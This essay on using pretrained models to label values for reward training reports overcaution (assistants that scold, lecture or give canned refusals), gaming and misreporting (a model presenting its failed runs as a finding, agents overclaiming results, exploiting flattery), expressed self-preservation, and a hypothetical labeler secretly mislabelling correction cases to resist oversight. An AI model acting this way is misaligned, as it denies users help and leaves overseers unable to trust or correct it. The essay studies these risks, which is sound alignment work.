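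Mistakes about values are likely to follow a pattern, since a value is a disposition to judge many cases in the same way. A labeling model that favors warm comments will favor them for every poem. The benchmark evidence also suggests a pattern, because ICM's errors had different effects from random errors at the same rate. The learned reward model's cosine of 0.98 offers limited reassurance, because it describes a single step on mathematics problems. Correctness accounts for much of the difference between good and bad answers to those problems, whereas tone could account for most of it on the poem.

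Small differences may also accumulate. When Wilson and colleagues trained a model on its own votes for 20 steps, the gap between the reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points. With correct labels, it stayed at 9 or 10. On a separate test, the accuracy of the model's majority answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct labels, even though the two rewards had pointed in almost the same direction at most of the steps the researchers examined. They can't yet explain the whole gap.

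With elicited rewards like those in the Claude runs, unlike with votes, the labeling model finishes before reinforcement learning begins, so a wrong judgment can't gain support as the assistant changes. Some feedback occurs earlier, when ICM retrains copies of the model on their own labels, but only for a few rounds. The assistant can still exploit a fixed error, as the poem example shows. Sonnet's assistant had not collapsed after 250,000 episodes, at least according to the Opus reward model. But an evaluator with the same leaning towards flattery would have scored a flattering assistant highly, so this result can't rule out the slower kind of failure.

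### When a model prefers its own writing

A model's preference for its own output would be one systematic error. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results against the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met that standard, and that on research tasks the models preferred their own output to better human work.

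Other results from Epoch show models misjudging their own research. In a pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that AI agents trying to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the gains from a human-designed one.

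These were finished assistants assessing research, and overrating one's results is different from preferring one's style. They don't show that a pretrained model favors its own kind of answer when it labels replies for helpfulness. For rewards based on an answer's probability, however, the preference follows from the mathematics. If p is the model's distribution over answers and q is another writer's, the model's own answers have a higher average log-probability by

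KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

H measures how varied each writer's answers are, and KL measures how much the two writers differ. If both are equally varied, only KL remains, which is positive whenever they write differently. Suppose the model opens 90% of its comments on poems with praise and 10% with a question, while a human critic does the reverse. The model's openings score −0.33 on average and the critic's −2.08, regardless of how good the comments are.

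ICM uses the model's verdict instead, so it doesn't have this preference built in, but a familiar style could still influence the verdict. The comparisons that Anthropic collected to train its commercial models probably include answers by earlier Claude models, and recent training text contains many conversations with AI assistants. If a pretrained model's labels favor the style of those answers, the reward model will reward that style, and the assistant will use it more often. If developers then use the assistant's answers in the next round of comparisons, the style can become even more common without anyone having judged it more helpful or harmless.

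Human judges have a similar weakness, since the scientists in Evans's study rated ideas more highly when the ideas resembled their own. But when many people label the data, their different tastes partly cancel out, whereas a single model's taste affects every label, as the length rule did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could measure the effect by rewriting each answer in the other's style without changing its content, then counting how many labels change.

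## Adding the developer's intent through written principles, a few labels and human checks

ICM needs no human labels, but Wen and colleagues don't want to leave the choice of values to the model. They propose, but don't test, combining ICM with a *constitution*, a list of written principles for an assistant's behavior. The model would judge whether response A follows the constitution more closely than response B, instead of whether A is "more helpful and harmless". The rest of the procedure would stay the same. People would write the constitution and check that the model interprets it as they intended.

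A developer could also elicit a separate label for each principle. On the weak poem, a principle about honesty and one about kindness might favor different comments. Separate labels would show the developer this conflict, whereas with a single label for the whole constitution, the model would resolve it without the developer seeing it.

### Constitutional AI

Labels based on written principles are older than ICM. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to decline harmful requests without any human labels for harm. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and had it answer prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The assistant then criticized its own answer using one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and rewrote it. After four such rounds,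 the researchers trained a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

This new model then wrote pairs of answers to about 183,000 prompts of the same kind. A pretrained model, given a few hand-written examples, judged each pair under a randomly drawn principle. One principle was to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The reward model learned from these model-written harm labels and from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.

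Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than an older one trained on human labels for harm. The older assistant often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions, while the new one almost never did. Bai and colleagues attribute the refusals to their earlier instructions, which told workers to pick the more harmless answer, since an answer with no content is harmless. But for the final comparison they told evaluators to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, which put the older assistant at a disadvantage. The principles conveyed Anthropic's revised intent better than labels collected under the old instructions, but human labels collected under the new instructions might have done equally well.

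The principles also had unintended effects. After too much training, the assistant scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers noticed this by reading its answers, and rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. In another example, a user asked how to shoplift, and the assistant rewrote its answer to condemn theft. In its fourth critique, it then objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the user had not mentioned children.

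Bai and colleagues got much better results when they trained the reward model on the judge's probabilities than when they rounded them to 0 or 1. ICM's labels are only true or false, so they don't record how confident the judge was. Suppose a judge always gives a flattering comment on a poem a 0.55 probability of being the better one. Training on that probability gives the flattering comment a reward 0.2 points higher, as in the previous section's example. After rounding, the flattering comment is labeled better in every comparison, and the gap in reward keeps growing as training continues.

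A commenter in the forum discussion of Wen and colleagues' announcement doubted that an overconfident reward does much harm, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which answer scores higher. But rounding the scores makes a slight preference for flattery count as much as a near-certain preference for a working program over a broken one.

### A single principle

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of principles. They expressed it in nine questions and drew one at random for each comparison. In two of them, the model had to pick the answer that a certain kind of person would prefer, such as someone who deeply loves humanity. The developer then conveys its intent by describing a person, and the model predicts that person's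 choice. In four others, the model had to pick the answer that indicated the AI had good preferences or goals, which rewards an assistant for professing good motives whether or not it acts on them.

The study focused on undesirable traits, including a stated desire for power or self-preservation. One experiment isolated the effect of the wording by training two reward models on the same questions and pairs of answers, but with different labels. One model's labels came from principles written against each trait, and the other's came from the nine general questions. On some traits, the general version did nearly as well as the specific one. But when the trait was an AI's insistence on having its own identity, the general version preferred the less insistent answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. The researchers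 considered it undesirable, but a model could hardly infer that from the phrase "best for humanity".

The general principle worked only with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. In one test, that model beat a reward model trained on human labels at recognizing the less harmful of two answers. The test used 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers agreed, so the developer's intent, the text distribution and the predicted human verdict probably coincide on most of them.

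Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants on the general principle. One assistant's reward also included human labels for helpfulness. It was as helpful as a constitutional AI assistant and nearly as harmless, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. Another, trained without those labels, became evasive after about 250 steps. Both declined to take a position on immigration. A developer might well want the same restraint on assisted dying, but none of the nine questions mentions neutrality. The assistants' neutrality may have come from the model's own idea of what is good for humanity, or from training on so many questions about an AI's desires.

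Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that their method lets the AI system interpret the principle. They expect the interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and presumably on the pretraining data. On this view, where the principle is vague, the labels reflect the distribution of the pretraining text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a bias towards well-represented perspectives may be hard to detect before the developer releases the assistant.

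### What developers now write down

Developers have since published much longer statements of intent. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's agency and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and summarizes several provisions that the word "helpful" alone would not convey.

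Under one of OpenAI's rules, an assistant may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. A model that labels answers for helpfulness might prefer an assistant that quietly softened the email, but the rule forbids that even if the prediction is accurate.

Another provision requires the assistant to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and to be open about any disagreement. A third requires it to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. An assistant could be very helpful in the ordinary sense and still break either rule.

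Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. A rule may not cover an unforeseen case. An appeal to virtue covers more cases than a rule does, but its meaning depends more on the pretrained model's own concepts.

| Instruction | What the text settles | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer that is best for humanity | Humanity's good comes before the AI's interests | What that good is, and how to weigh one group's good against another's |
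| Choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say | Courtesy matters as well as ethics | How blunt a polite person may be about a bad poem |
| Support correction and shutdown, and disagree openly | Who prevails when the AI and its overseers disagree | Which actions count as undermining correction |

Developers' intentions also change. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI removed most of its earlier guidance on loving humanity, an idea close to one Kundu and colleagues tested. A developer who elicits labels based on a document can edit the document and elicit new labels, which is much faster than hiring people to relabel everything.

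Longer documents can still be misread. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

*C3AI* (2025) addresses how to choose principles rather than how a model interprets them. It applies a statistical method to 300 conversations and selects 15 of 58 Anthropic principles for training. To test interpretation, a developer could elicit labels with and without a provision and have people read the comparisons whose labels change. If none change, the model either already judged that way or ignored the provision, and people would need to read the labels to find out which.

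### How far a few labels go

Human labels can show what a principle means where its wording is unclear, and the idealized model of judges from the theory section suggests how many labels a developer needs. Suppose the pretrained model gives a probability of 2% to a judge with the developer's standard and 98% to an ordinary judge. It predicts the first judge's labels correctly with probability 0.94 and the second's with probability 0.95. On a case where the judges disagree, a label that follows the developer's standard is 0.94/0.05, or about 19, times as probable under the developer's judge. One such label in the prompt raises that judge's probability from 2% to 28%, and two raise it to 88%. On cases where the judges agree, even hundreds of labels would not raise it.

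The same few labels have much less influence on a search like ICM's. Suppose the developer fixes three labels on disputed cases and the program finds 1,000 others. If the 1,000 follow the ordinary judge, contradicting the fixed labels lowers the mutual predictability score by 8.8 points. But the ordinary judge is slightly more predictable, which raises the score by 10.6 points over 1,000 labels. The highest-scoring set therefore follows the ordinary judge and contradicts the developer's labels. Four fixed labels would reverse this result, but with 10,000 other labels the developer would need 37.

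These numbers depend on invented probabilities, but they suggest giving human labels extra weight in the score, or using them afterwards to accept or reject a whole set. The examples also need to vary. If the candid comment is always the shorter one, a preference for short comments explains the labels just as well as a preference for candor does.

### Honesty where people hold false beliefs

A pretrained model's concept of truth will probably match the developer's intent on factual questions that the model can answer. ICM's labels for an author's gender, for example, were far more accurate than human readers' guesses. But the word "helpful" doesn't specify that a model should prefer an unwelcome correction to a pleasing falsehood. A participant in the forum discussion thought the important test would be when an AI knows what people want to hear and believes something else. The closest evidence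 is discouraging, since adding a professor's answer to the prompt made most methods less accurate.

OpenAI's definition of honesty is more specific than the everyday word. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the definition covers what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Under this definition, an assistant can't claim to have tested a program it never ran, even if that would satisfy the user.

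Separating the factual question from the preference would help. The model could first label each claim as true or false, in a prompt that doesn't mention what the user believes. A written principle would then give accuracy priority over agreement with the user. Experts could check the results on well-documented misconceptions that many users hold. The poem is harder because its quality is partly a matter of taste, so the developer would need to describe the intended judge, for example an editor who has never met the poet.

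### Refusal of harmful requests

For clearly dangerous requests, the pretrained concept of harm should match the developer's intent fairly well. Pretrained judges supplied the harm labels in both the 2022 and 2023 experiments, and the resulting assistants were about as harmless as any that developers could then train with other methods. The assistant trained on Claude 4 Sonnet's own labels also did well on safety, although the evaluator may have shared Sonnet's leanings.

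The model's judgments are less likely to match the developer's intent on borderline requests and on how to refuse. A security engineer and a burglar may want the same information about a lock. A general concept of harm can't settle how much an assistant should tell them, because that depends on the developer's policies, the product and the evidence about who is asking. A model's labels may also track rudeness instead of harm, much as most of the elicitation methods produced labels for sexually explicit comments that tracked toxicity.

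Specific principles are the most useful addition. Kundu and colleagues found that detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm than the general principle did. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles made little difference to how harmless the rewritten answers were, so a developer should add principles about the borderline cases, with a few human labels for each, rather than simply add more principles. People also need to read samples of the assistant's refusals, because lectures and unwanted reassurance can score well on harmlessness.

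### Acceptance of correction

The pretrained concept is least reliable here. The word "helpful" alone doesn't settle whether an assistant should accept a correction it considers mistaken, and "best for humanity" might even favor resistance, because an assistant convinced that its present aims are good could conclude that humanity would be worse off if the developer changed them. Ordinary web text about AI probably makes this worse, since Tice and colleagues found that removing most of it made models choose misaligned actions less often.

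Kundu and colleagues' results fit this concern. Training on the general principle reduced expressions of power-seeking and of a survival instinct, but the assistants scored about the same as those trained by other methods on *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction. The corrigibility test combined questions about changes that would make an assistant more, equally or less helpful, honest and harmless. A developer most needs to know whether an assistant accepts only the changes it agrees with, and can't tell this from a combined score.

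An explicit rule such as OpenAI's is therefore essential, and so are human labels for the cases it covers. These should include pairs in which one assistant objects openly and then complies, while the other sounds cooperative but secretly preserves its old aims. The assistant's agreement with the rule isn't enough to show that training has worked. The AI dispatchers that Baines and colleagues trained kept endorsing a charter they no longer followed. Developers should test what the assistant does when it could avoid correction, and shouldn't rely on elicited labels alone for this behavior.

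### The case for and against eliciting values this way

Supporters can argue that a pretrained model has more moral knowledge than any group of contractors, because its training text covers more traditions, professions and unusual situations than they know. It also doesn't get tired or run out of time. Bai and colleagues add that 16 principles anyone can read are more transparent than tens of thousands of human labels, which companies often keep private and whose combined effect nobody can grasp.

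A critic can reply that written principles are only partly transparent. People can read them, but what the model takes "harmful" or "best" to mean depends on billions of parameters and on training text that the developer may never have examined, and nobody chose those meanings. Human labelers have biases too, but a developer can at least ask them what they meant or hire different ones.

Supporters can answer part of this objection well by letting the public help choose the principles. Anthropic (2023) collected 1,127 suggested rules and 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes per person, and distilled them into a constitution of 75 principles. Most statements had broad support, although voters fell into two distinct opinion groups. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes a way to derive candidate principles from the views of potentially millions of people. But voting on principles doesn't determine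 how the model will interpret them. Under one of the 75 principles, the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities", which leaves nearly all of the judgment about what is good to the model.

Another objection is that errors in the labels go unnoticed. If a model misreads a principle consistently, its labels will still be coherent, and nobody can measure the error without correct labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have barely observed. The best reply is that human labelers also make mistakes without noticing, as did the evaluators who approved faulty programs in the 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. Eliciting labels also frees people from routine comparisons, so a developer can have experts study the disputed ones, but this answers the objection only if the developer pays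 for those checks.

The most serious objection is that a labeling model with aims of its own could label ordinary comparisons correctly and favor its aims on the few that affect them. Canavan and colleagues did not test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. Requiring coherent labels does not prevent this, because labels that consistently favor resisting correction are easy to predict. Suppose 50 of 5,000 comparisons concern correction and the model mislabels them all. Overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, and a random check of 100 labels has a 36% chance of missing all 50.

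Supporters can reply that a pretrained model is a safer labeler than a finished assistant because no one has trained it to pursue goals. That makes a stable hidden aim less likely, but a model trained on many stories about scheming machines might still label comparisons as such a machine would. Labels from a second model trained on different text would reveal some manipulation, but not a bias that both models share. The developer can avoid most of this uncertainty for the comparisons about correction by having people label all 50, which is a manageable number.
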